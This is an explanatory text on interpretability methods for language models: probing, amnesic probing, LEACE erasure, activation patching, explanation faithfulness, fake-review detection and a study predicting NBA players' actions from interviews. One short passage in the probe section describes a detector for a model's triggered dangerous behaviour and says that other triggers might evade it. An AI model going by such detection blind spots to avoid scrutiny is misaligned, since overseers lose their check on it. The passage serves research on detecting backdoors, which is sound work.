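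Probe accuracy was a poor guide to a property's importance. Its rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy was about −0.09, where 0 means no relation. A correlation across only six properties could easily miss a moderate relation, and the number of directions removed also varied greatly between properties. Elazar and colleagues therefore avoid ranking the properties by importance.

As a further control, they gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If the model has lost only that property, its accuracy should recover. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the removal, partly because the retraining itself helps. For grammatical links, it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too.

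When the researchers masked the word to be predicted, as in BERT's pretraining, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was mainly on grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In one sentence, the model predicted "rotate" instead of "and" after the removal.

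### Redundant copies and later layers

If removing a property changes nothing, the model may still use it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the same information may exist in another form or reach the output by another route. For example, the model may have already used information about phrase boundaries before the last layer. The experiments with masked words give this some support, since removing that information did the most harm in layers 5 to 7, though the effect for the start of a phrase was small.

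Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, and trained new probes on the layers after it. The accuracy of these probes fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers can recover the property from what remains.

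Removing part-of-speech information lowered word accuracy most in layer 11, by 41 points. Tenney and colleagues' probes had located this information early in the network, but they measured where it is easiest to extract. The layer where a property matters most to the output may come much later.

### Damage to correlated properties

A drop in accuracy can be misleading too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use features correlated with a property even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers classifiers trained to keep the training examples as far as possible from the boundary between labels. Such a probe gives some weight to a correlated feature if that moves the hardest examples further from the boundary.

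Suppose a model predicts a person's profession from the first number in a vector, where a positive number means "surgeon", and the second number encodes gender. One person's vector is h = (1, 3). A perfect gender probe would have the direction (0, 1), and removing it would leave (1, 0) and the same prediction. But if most surgeons in the data are men, the probe might learn the direction w = (1, 2) instead. Since h·w = 7 and ‖w‖² = 5, removing w gives (1, 3) − 1.4 × (1, 2) = (−0.4, 0.2). The first number is now negative, so the prediction changes even though the model never used gender.

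To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect contradictions between sentences. Contradictions often contain words such as "nobody" or "never", but the researchers trained the model on data where the presence of these words did not vary, so the model had no reason to rely on them. They then used INLP to remove information about negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, the model's accuracy eventually fell to that of random guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the model used negation.

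Comparing with random directions doesn't solve this problem, because random directions are less likely to coincide with the ones the task depends on. Giving the correct label back to the model is a better check. If the model has lost its ability to recognise contradictions, telling it which sentences contain "never" should restore only part of that ability.

### Exact linear erasure

INLP can remove hundreds of directions, so researchers looked for a gentler method. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than ignoring the vectors exactly when the vectors for every label have the same average. (Better here means a lower loss on any of the usual training objectives.) One can therefore erase a property from linear classifiers by making these averages equal. If x is a hidden vector and μ the average of all vectors, the method computes

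x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part correlated with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the property while keeping the average squared change to the vectors as small as possible.

*LEACE* removed information about 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT-Base by taking out only 17 dimensions. INLP took out 360, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. With LEACE, the removal had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect.

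*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the amnesic experiments for three properties and also tested mean projection. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other vectors to the average for that label. The table gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. Without any removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

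| Method | Type of grammatical link | Part of speech, 45 labels | Part of speech, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. With the other two methods, removing the property always did more harm than removing random directions. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. Removing the 12 parts of speech with LEACE lowers accuracy by 4 points, compared with 32 in Elazar and colleagues' experiment.

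LEACE's erasure is exact only for linear classifiers. In the earlier example, two entries are each 0 or 1, and the label depends on whether they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, the average vector for both labels is (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing and a nonlinear probe can still predict every label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased vectors with nonlinear classifiers. LEACE also doesn't solve the problem of correlated properties. If surgeons in the data are mostly men, making the averages for men and women equal also removes some information about profession.

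Later layers can also rebuild an erased property, but this problem is easier to address. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which erases a property from every layer in turn, taking earlier erasures into account. In LLaMA-7B, a text-generating model, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

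### Swapping a property between two inputs

Researchers can also replace a property instead of removing it. In activation patching, as Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers run the model on an input that has the property and save the part of a hidden vector that lies along the probe's directions. They then run the model on an input without the property and replace the corresponding part of the new hidden vector with the saved part. If the output shifts towards the property, the model uses something in that part of the vector.

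In the earlier example, "cat" was (4, 0), the sum of (2, 2) along the probe's direction and (2, −2) perpendicular to it. Replacing the first part with the matching part of "walk", (−2, −2), gives (0, −4). The probe now classifies the word as a verb, while the rest of the vector still comes from "cat". If the model uses this direction for parts of speech, its predictions should suit a verb.

Removal tests whether the model needs the information, and patching tests whether the information is enough to change the output. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) also changes what the vectors encode, instead of only deleting it, to study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Patching requires the researcher to choose the layer, the token and the directions, and a swap can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally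 use.

### A mapping that can fit any network

Some researchers test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. They train a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rearranges a hidden vector so that certain entries should correspond to a step of the algorithm. They swap these entries between two inputs, reverse the map and let the model continue. The model matches the algorithm perfectly if it always gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

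Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, if there is no limit on the map's complexity. The main assumptions are that each input has its own hidden vector in every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some vector that can produce it. A complex enough map can then use complete information about the inputs and the network to produce the required answers, whatever the network normally computes.

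The experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks the answer. The match was perfect with a nonlinear map, even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task, but with a linear map it came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

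Hewitt and Liang had raised the same worry about powerful probes. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the theorem is also a stronger version of an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps matched poorly on names that did not occur in training, but they did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. Testing on new inputs is therefore a useful but incomplete safeguard. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the step the researcher is looking for.

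These results undermine amnesic probing less, because it only deletes directions and has no flexible map that could learn the task. But they mean that a successful swap is weak evidence if the researcher trained a complex map to make it succeed.

### What probes are good for

Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are most useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model. For example, a probe might find that the advertisement classifier's vectors encode whether a dog is good with children. Researchers would still need to erase that information and see whether the predicted chance of a reply changes before telling owners that the classifier takes it into account.

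They also consider probes suitable for showing that information is present, comparing layers, checking whether vectors reveal sensitive information, and screening before a closer analysis. They advise against using a probe alone to claim that a model uses a property, conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent, or judge whether a model is safe.

Using a probe as a detector requires no causal claim. The detector of dangerous behaviour described earlier worked although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor any such behaviour. The model's hidden vectors for triggered and ordinary prompts were so different that many directions could separate them. The model doesn't have to use the detector's direction, as long as that direction continues to separate the two kinds of prompt. A flagged prompt is then a good reason to stop and investigate, but the absence of flags doesn't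 show that the model is safe, because another trigger might affect the hidden vectors differently.

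## Why behaviour is harder to explain than a property of the text

Erasing or swapping a property can show whether a model uses it, but only if someone can identify which texts have it. Linguists can label parts of speech by reading the words, but nobody can tell from a text what a person went on to do.

### Three labels for one review

Suppose a guest writes "The staff were lovely, but the walls were thin" and books a room at a rival hotel the next day. A researcher could train a BERT-style model to predict the part of speech of "thin", the sentiment of the review or the guest's next booking. The part of speech and the sentiment are linguistic labels, which a competent reader can check against the text. The booking is a behavioural label, which records what a person did and which the researcher has to learn from outside the text.

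| | Part of speech of "thin" | Sentiment of the review | The writer's next booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply the label | Anyone who knows some grammar | Most readers, with some disagreement | Someone with access to booking records |
| Words that justify it | "thin" and its neighbours | "lovely", "but", "thin" | Unknown, perhaps none |
| Could the same text have another label? | Only if the sentence is ambiguous | Rarely, for example if the writer is being sarcastic | Yes, if another guest wrote the same words |

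Oved, Feder and Reichart (2019) contrast sentiment with action in *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*. An observer can easily guess whether a film review is positive. It is unclear which part of a pre-game interview reveals a basketball player's mental state, and even less clear how that state will affect what the player does.

A behavioural label can concern the past, such as whether the writer of a review really stayed at the hotel, but the text still doesn't settle it. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, point out that a dishonest writer could copy a genuine review word for word. The two texts would be identical but have different labels, and no model that sees only the text could get both right.

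*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) makes a similar distinction between emulating and discovering. A model emulates when people supply the correct answers, as in recognising objects in photographs, and discovers when the labels come from observing what people did, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail. Explanations of an emulating model mainly help developers find its faults. A discovering model may be more accurate than people, so an explanation of it might teach them something. The two are ends of a continuum, since a novice can also learn from a model that emulates experts.

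### The argument in five premises

The argument that attention and probing carry over poorly to behavioural labels goes as follows:

1. No reader can check the label or mark the words that justify it, so nobody can judge whether an explanation is plausible.
2. The signal is spread over tone and topic, so scores for single words miss it.
3. Accuracy is often barely above the baseline, so many different models fit the data equally well.
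4. Text reveals who is speaking, when and about what, so the model may simply recognise the person or the occasion.
5. Explaining the model is not the same as explaining the person.

There is a good objection to each premise, but some of the objections are much stronger than others.

### Judging an explanation without knowing the answer

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) gives an example of how readers can judge explanations of sentiment. It compares two lists of the ten words ranked as most important when BERT classified a review of a burrito restaurant. The list based on attention weights included "dinner", "places" and a full stop. The list from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to BERT's predictions for altered copies of the text, included "fresh" and "favorite". Only "enough" was on both lists.

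Readers can see that the review is favourable, and that "favorite" is a better reason for saying so than a full stop. If the model had instead predicted whether the writer would return within a week, "dinner" might be as good a reason as "favorite". Readers would still find one list more convincing, but they would be guessing about how diners behave.

The objection is that tests of faithfulness don't need a reader. A researcher can delete "dinner" and run the model again whatever the label records. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels from people in such tests. A method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. This objection seems to me decisive in principle for anyone who only wants to know how the model works.

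*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that two of the tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that the writer of a long review will not return, and each explanation picks out one word.

| Chosen word | Probability with only this word | Probability without this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
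|---|---|---|---|---|
| thin | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| but | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

"Thin" does better on sufficiency because the word alone is almost enough for the prediction. It does worse on comprehensiveness because the review also complains of noise, so the model can make the same prediction without "thin". Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle the choice between these measures, which must depend on the purpose of the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also describes testing faithfulness as an open problem, since the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

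### Detecting fake hotel reviews

Deception is a good test of whether people can judge explanations of a behavioural label. Lai and Tan used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by people whom researchers had paid to imagine a stay. Lai and Tan asked participants to tell the two apart, with different kinds of help from a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Eighty people received each kind of help, and each person judged 20 reviews.

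| Help from the classifier | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Its prediction | 61.9% |
| Its prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Its prediction, with its ten most important words highlighted | 72.5% |
| Its prediction and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without help, people did no better than guessing, so they could not check the label. Highlighting words without showing the prediction improved their accuracy only slightly. This small gain may have come from the practice examples, because one participant had noticed many instances of "my" in a fake review during the introduction and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

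People were also poor judges of the explanations. They agreed with the classifier's prediction 78.7% of the time when the important words were highlighted. When random words were highlighted, they still agreed 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than with no highlighting. The real highlights had a larger effect, so people got some information from them. But someone who agreed with an 87% accurate classifier 78.7% of the time, regardless of whether it was right, would be correct in 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71%, of cases. The participants' 72.5% is hardly better, which suggests that the highlights mostly made them agree more often and did little to help them spot mistakes.

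The follow-up by Lai, Liu and Tan included BERT. After a short training session, people were right about 60% of the time without further help and about 70% with highlights in two colours, one for each label. Highlights from a linear classifier helped most, followed by LIME's highlights for BERT and then BERT's attention weights, although BERT was the more accurate model (90.9% against 86.3%). The comparison is a little unfair because attention weights are never negative, so they can't show which label a word supports, and single-colour highlights had made no significant difference in another of their experiments.

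In all these experiments, people guess the true label. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used the same collection of reviews but asked participants to guess whether BERT would call a review genuine or fake. Participants then edited the review to make BERT less confident without changing the opinion of the hotel. They saw explanations while practising but not during the test. For two of the groups, the explanations came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT.

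| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses about BERT | Test reviews on which edits changed BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the linear imitator | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same, plus the imitator's 20 strongest words for each label | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses, which were only a little better than chance. Editing showed clearer differences. LIME and integrated gradients, which explain one prediction at a time, gave no lasting benefit, but a list of words that BERT generally associates with each label more than doubled the success rate. (The improvement from the word weights alone was not statistically significant at the usual level.)

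So an explanation of a model of behaviour can be useful, and researchers can measure how useful, even if no reader knows the true label. This measurement does not quite test faithfulness, because the imitator agreed with BERT on 88.2% of reviews but may have reached those answers in a different way.

### The words people mark and the words BERT relies on

The first premise also assumes that readers can mark the words that justify a linguistic label. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) tested this assumption for style in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* They asked people whether each of 500 texts was polite, positive or offensive, or expressed one of five emotions, and which words gave that impression. Three people judged each combination of text and style. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to recognise the same styles and scored each word's importance with a version of integrated gradients.

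The scores that people and BERT gave to words matched only loosely, with the highest correlations for joy (0.288) and sentiment (0.273). In one polite sentence, people marked "understand", "like" and "accept", whereas BERT treated "accept" as a sign of politeness and the other two as signs of rudeness. BERT also relied on topic words, such as "movies" and "baseball" for joy, probably because people in its training data were happy about those topics.

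BERT recognised offensive texts with an F1 of 98.0, but the correlation between its scores for the offensiveness of individual words and people's scores was only 0.088. The correlation was 0.224 for words that appeared more often, so some of the mismatch is noise from rare words.

People did not agree with each other about individual words either, with average agreement of 27.7%, compared with 73.2% on whole texts. If readers can't agree on which words make a sentence polite, no model can match them closely, and a mismatch is weak evidence against the model's explanation. Hayati and colleagues avoid saying that BERT is wrong where it differs from people.

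Asking people to mark the words that support a label works well for parts of speech and poorly for politeness, and it has no clear meaning for a prediction about whether someone will book next week. Since politeness is also a property of the text, this makes the contrast with behaviour less sharp. Behaviour differs more clearly in whether people can check the label itself. Most people can tell from reading a text whether it is offensive, but not whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel.

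### When no single word matters much

Suppose a review's weary tone adds 0.30 to the predicted probability that the writer won't return. If 60 words contribute equally to that tone, each gets a score of 0.005. A mention of "parking" that adds 0.04 will rank first in any list of important words, although the tone has more than seven times the effect.

Researchers can also score whole sentences instead of words. Because SHAP values and integrated gradients add up, they can sum the scores of the words in a sentence. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) also applied SHAP directly to sentences, removing and restoring each one as a unit. For two BERT models that differed only in their random initialisation, the top-scoring quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of film reviews, while the top quarter of words was never identical. Some of this difference arises because a review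 has far fewer sentences than words, and a shorter list is easier to match.

Across four BERT-style models, sentence scores were more stable than word scores for film reviews and medical abstracts. But for Wikipedia articles labelled as promotional or neutral in tone, word scores were more stable in all four models. Of the three tasks, this one is most like the weary review. Three data sets are too few to tell whether tone was the reason, but it could have been. If six sentences share the tone equally, each gets a score of 0.05, and tiny differences between models decide which ranks first.

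Highlighted sentences did not clearly help people either. On the Wikipedia task, people were right 62% of the time without highlights, 61% with highlighted words and 65% with highlighted sentences, and these differences were not statistically significant. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% without highlights to 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words.

Scoring larger units therefore only partly addresses the second premise. It works when the signal is in one passage, such as a complaint about the walls. But a tone or a recurring topic runs through many sentences, and ranking sentences can't identify it.

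### Weak predictions and many good models

Suppose a model predicts whether players will shoot better or worse than usual, and it is right for 54% of 500 test interviews. If the two outcomes are equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so the model may be no better than guessing. It would also be unclear whether the model is better than a second one that is right 52% of the time and relies on different words.

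Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes it to noise in the world, and says there should be less of it in problems where near-perfect prediction is possible. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises how this happens, using a theory from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). When outcomes are uncertain, a model's measured error varies more between samples of data, so it is easier to overfit the training examples. Models that range from simple to complex can then all perform about equally well. Zafar and colleagues found in their earlier study that even accurate text classifiers can disagree about which words are important when only their random initialisation differs. Noisy labels should make this worse.

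A weak effect can still be real. With 5,000 test interviews instead of 500, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, and 54% accuracy would be clearly better than guessing. If the same words also stayed important in most retrained models and in a new season, we could reasonably call the effect stable. A shift of a few percentage points can matter to a coach or a hotel chain.

One advantage of the Rashomon effect is that a simple model may be among the many equally good ones, and a researcher could use it in place of BERT. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* notes that this works when the simple model is trained on the real, noisy outcomes. A simple model trained to imitate an already chosen complex model will generally be less accurate. But reading a simple model explains only that model's predictions, and another that fits equally well may rely on different words.

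Models can also predict some behavioural labels accurately. In the comparison by Lai, Cai and Tan, BERT reached 90.9% on fake hotel reviews, close to its 92.2% on the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The third premise applies to many predictions of behaviour, but not all, and researchers can check whether it applies to a given case by looking at the accuracy and the size of the test set.

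### Recognising the speaker

A player who mentions a teammate, a city or an old injury reveals a lot about who they are. If that player usually shoots from long range, a model can predict long-range shots from the teammate's name without learning anything about the player's state of mind.

Oved and colleagues guard against this by predicting whether players will be above or below their own recent average. This removes constant differences between players, but a player's identity can still help predict the outcome. Suppose one player commits 0, 0, 0 and 4 fouls in four periods, and another commits 0, 2, 2 and 2. The first player is below their average of 1 in three of the four periods, and the second is above their average of 1.5 in three of the four. A model given only the players' names could be right 75% of the time.

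Researchers usually address this by splitting the data by person, so that nobody in the test set also appears in the training set. If the model still predicts well, it can't be relying on what it learned about those individuals. The split controls well for identity, but it leaves fewer people in the test set. It controls less well for occasion and topic, because different people may talk about the same final in the same week.

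In the hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a strong sign of a fake, but this may not hold for hotels in other cities. Lai, Liu and Tan suggest that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Their random split of the reviews cannot test whether the pattern holds elsewhere, and neither could a split by hotel, because all 20 hotels are in Chicago. They point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific comparison, and so a sign of a real guest.

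The genuine reviews also came from users of a travel website, while the fake ones came from paid workers. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to tell these groups apart, rather than to tell honest from dishonest writing. Splitting the data can expose such a shortcut only if the data includes cases where it fails.

### From the model to the person

Even an explanation that is faithful, stable and free of shortcuts describes only the model, but people readily infer more from it. Before their large experiments, Lai, Liu and Tan watched 16 engineering students work through the reviews. All 12 who had trained on highlighted examples were confused about why the model associated certain words with fake reviews, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Those reasons may be correct, but the highlights are not evidence for them.

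An explanation can still suggest what to test. Lai, Liu and Tan want tools that prompt people to propose a theory and check it by adding or removing words. This check shows whether the theory is true of the model, but finding out whether it is true of writers requires new data. For example, researchers could ask each person to review one hotel they know and one they have never visited, in several cities, and count how often they name the city. Researchers might not have thought to count this without the model.

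Sometimes people only need an explanation of the model. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must state the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues explain that these must reflect the actual basis of the decision. The explanation can be correct even if the model was wrong about whether the applicant would have repaid. The fifth premise is true, but it matters only to those who want to understand or change what people do.

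### A probe for a mental state

Probes also need labelled examples of the property they look for. Oved and colleagues suggest that their models may have picked up the players' "emotional state", a term they say they use freely and which doesn't correspond directly to the concept in psychology. Their data contain interviews and records of play, but no record of how any player felt, so they have no labels for training a probe for nervousness, for example.

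Researchers could use a substitute label for nervousness, but each option changes the question. Readers could mark the interviews that sound nervous, and a probe could learn to predict their judgements. The label would then describe the language, like politeness in the study by Hayati and colleagues, and a player who hides nerves well would get the wrong label. Researchers could also treat a bad game as a sign of nerves. But a probe trained on that label predicts performance, as the original model already did, so it can't show that nervousness links the interview to the game.

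A questionnaire before each interview would be better, although players might not answer honestly, and it can't be given for past interviews. Even with good labels, a successful probe would show only that nervousness is decodable from the model's representations. Amnesic probing and LEACE could help test whether the model uses that information, but they need the same labels.

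## Predicting basketball players' actions from interviews

In 2020, Oved and colleagues combined interviews that professional basketball players gave before and after games with play-by-play records of what the players did on court. They used this data to build what they believed was the first model that predicts players' actions from their language. They wanted to know whether interviews contain information that past statistics lack, and whether that information reflects the player's emotional state.

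### Interviews, games and labels

The transcripts cover 36 leading NBA players from the 2004–05 season to June 2018. Oved and colleagues collected 2,144 interviews and combined those that a player gave between the same two games, which left 1,337. They matched each interview with the player's next game. Treating each quarter of a game (a "period") separately gave 5,226 interview-period pairs. Nearly all the games are from the playoffs, where two teams play each other up to seven times in a row. Each player has between 9 interviews (Kyle Lowry) and 122 (LeBron James).

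The paper usually describes these as pre-game interviews, but its conclusion refers to a mixture of pre-game and post-game interviews, so a text may include the player's comments on the previous game.

The model had to predict whether a player would be above or below his own average on each of seven measures:

- fouls committed
- points scored
- shooting accuracy, the share of his shots that went in
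- pass risk, the number of times he lost the ball divided by that number plus his assists (passes that led directly to a basket)
- shot risk, the share of his shots taken from long range, where a basket is worth three points instead of two
- average distance of his two-point shots
- average distance of his three-point shots

A player who averages 2.5 fouls a game and commits 3 in a game gets the label "above" for that game. Comparing each player with his own average puts a star scorer and a defensive specialist on the same scale, so the model can learn from all the players together. In the paper's introduction, the average covers a player's recent games, but the formula uses all his games in the data, including those after the game being predicted.

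### A model that weighs questions and answers

The best text-only model splits an interview into pairs of a question and its answer. It feeds each pair to BERT-Large, with a SEP token between the two, and keeps the CLS vector from the last layer. An attention layer then gives each pair a weight, and the weights sum to 1. If qᵢ is the vector for pair i and αᵢ its weight, the model computes

v = Σ αᵢqᵢ

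probability of "above" = sigmoid(w·v + b)

The sigmoid function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the attention layer, w and b. Suppose an interview has three pairs that would score 0.5, −1 and 0.2 on their own, with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The total score is 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.26, which gives a probability of 0.56.

Oved and colleagues kept BERT frozen to save computation, although Devlin and colleagues had warned that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary without fine-tuning. Continuing BERT's pretraining on the interviews lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on average, perhaps because two million words are too few.

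The attention weights in this model should be easier to interpret than those inside BERT, because BERT processes each pair separately and no information passes between answers before the model adds them up. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed best with other measures of importance in simple models of this kind. However, a large weight would only point to an answer, not to the part of it that mattered. Oved and colleagues did not use the weights as explanations.

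### How much the interviews helped

The table gives accuracy for whole games. Each figure in the third column is for the best of three models that used only the player's past performance.

| Measure | Common-class baseline | Past performance only | BERT, text only | BERT, text and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouls | 50.4 | 50.1 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
| Points | 52.4 | 54.9 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
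| Shooting accuracy | 50.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| Pass risk | 52.8 | 51.9 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Shot risk | 57.3 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 61.2 |
| Two-point distance | 55.3 | 56.9 | 61.9 | 59.7 |
| Three-point distance | 58.9 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

The text-only model beat the common-class baseline on every measure, by 1.9 to 7.8 points. It also beat the models based on past performance, but these were weak baselines because their input showed only whether the player had been above or below average in his last three games, not by how much, and included nothing about the opponent or where the game took place.

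The test set contained 20% of the interviews, or about 267. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 267) ≈ 3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The baseline's accuracy hardly varies by chance, because the researchers kept the proportion of each label the same in the test set as in the full data. The 1.9-point gap for three-point distance could easily be due to chance. The 5.8-point gap for pass risk falls just short of statistical significance, and the other five gaps, between 6.1 and 7.8 points, just reach it.

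Even those five are less certain than this calculation suggests. Interviews from the same playoff series are not independent, because the player faces the same defenders throughout. If the 267 interviews carried only as much information as 150 independent ones, the margin of error would be about 8 points, more than any of the gaps. Oved and colleagues also singled out this model after comparing several. One of the past-performance models was right only 43.7% of the time on fouls, 6.7 points below the baseline, which may show how far chance can move a result.

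They report that the accuracy of their BERT models varied by only about 1 point across five rounds of training. This mainly shows that accuracy did not depend much on which interviews the models trained on. It doesn't show how much accuracy would change with new test interviews.

Still, all seven gaps are positive, and they average about 6 points. That would be surprising if the interviews were useless for prediction, even though the seven measures overlap. The interviews probably help, but how much is uncertain.

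Results for single periods were weaker. For pass risk, shot risk and both distances, no model that used text did better than the best model based on past performance. The labels for these measures are lopsided because many players take no three-point shots in a typical period. Always predicting the more common label was right 64% to 75% of the time. For points, the text-only BERT model was slightly less accurate than the baseline (53.7% against 54.1%), but adding past performance raised its accuracy to 58.5%.

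### Players and seasons the model already knew

Oved and colleagues chose the test interviews at random, so the same players appear in the training and test data. They say that each player's share of the interviews was roughly the same in both, which would put about 24 of LeBron James's interviews in the test set. The model could therefore use what it had learned about a particular player.

For some players, the shot-risk label can be predicted from identity alone. Shaquille O'Neal took no three-point shots in the recorded games, so his average shot risk is 0. The rule counts a result equal to the average as "above", so he is always labelled "above". Tim Duncan, Pau Gasol and Kevin Garnett took only 1% or 2% of their shots from long range, so in most games they took none and were below average. These three account for 9% of the interviews. The model predicted shot risk much more accurately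 for Duncan, O'Neal and Gasol than for players in general.

But the model did not memorise each player's usual label for every measure. On three-point distance it did worse than average for these players, even though O'Neal's label is again always the same. A fairer baseline, which the paper doesn't include, would predict each player's own most common label.

The model could also predict better by recognising the season. Players appear in the data for six seasons on average, and the league moved towards three-point shots over that time. A player's shot risk would therefore tend to be below his overall average in early seasons and above it in later ones. Similarly, if the third and fifth games of a series are in the training data, the model can learn how a player did against that opponent and use this to predict the fourth.

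The previous game's result is another clue. *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026), which collects athletes' post-match interviews, classified 12.9% of interviews after a loss as negative, compared with 4.6% after a win. A negative interview may therefore indicate that the team has just lost, and the loss could affect tactics in the next game regardless of how the player feels.

Some of the useful information may also come from the reporters, who know about injuries and tactics and whose questions are part of the text. Oved and colleagues included the questions because reporters choose them with the player's state in mind. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) found that the interviewer's words alone predicted patients' ratings of a clinical interview better than the patient's words did. This is less surprising in a clinical setting, since the patients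 were rating the interview itself, but it shows why researchers should test the two speakers' words separately.

With this split, the results support claims about how well the model would work on other interviews with the same players in the same years, but not on new players or future seasons.

### Topics instead of words

Oved and colleagues wanted to know what in the interviews led to the predictions. They considered tools such as SHAP and LIME unsuitable because these score words, and they were interested in something more abstract, such as a player's state of mind. So they described the interviews by topic, using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA).

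LDA is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It treats every text as if someone had written it by repeating two steps: choose a topic at random from the text's own mixture of topics, then choose a word at random from that topic. If θ(z) is the share of topic z in a text, the probability of a word is

p(word) = Σ θ(z) · p(word | z), summed over all topics

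Suppose "guard" has a probability of 0.02 in a topic about defence and 0.001 in a topic about enjoyment. In an interview that is 70% defence and 30% enjoyment, its probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143. LDA infers from the texts the topics and mixtures that best account for the words, using a Dirichlet distribution to describe how the mixtures vary between texts. It uses no labels, and each topic is just a list of word probabilities, so a person has to decide what the topic is about.

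The researchers fitted LDA to the training interviews and chose 36 topics, the number that gave the most coherent word lists. For each measure, they divided the test interviews by whether the text-only BERT model predicted "above" or "below". They then looked for the topic whose share was most elevated in the "above" group. The table shows the five most likely words in each of these topics.

| Measure | Top words | Oved and colleagues' interpretation |
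|---|---|---|
| Fouls | aggressive, defensively, guard, adjustment, transition | Aggressive and defensive play |
| Points | fun, star, see, great, think | Joyfulness |
| Shooting accuracy | year, team, season, championship, think | Importance of the game, long-term thinking |
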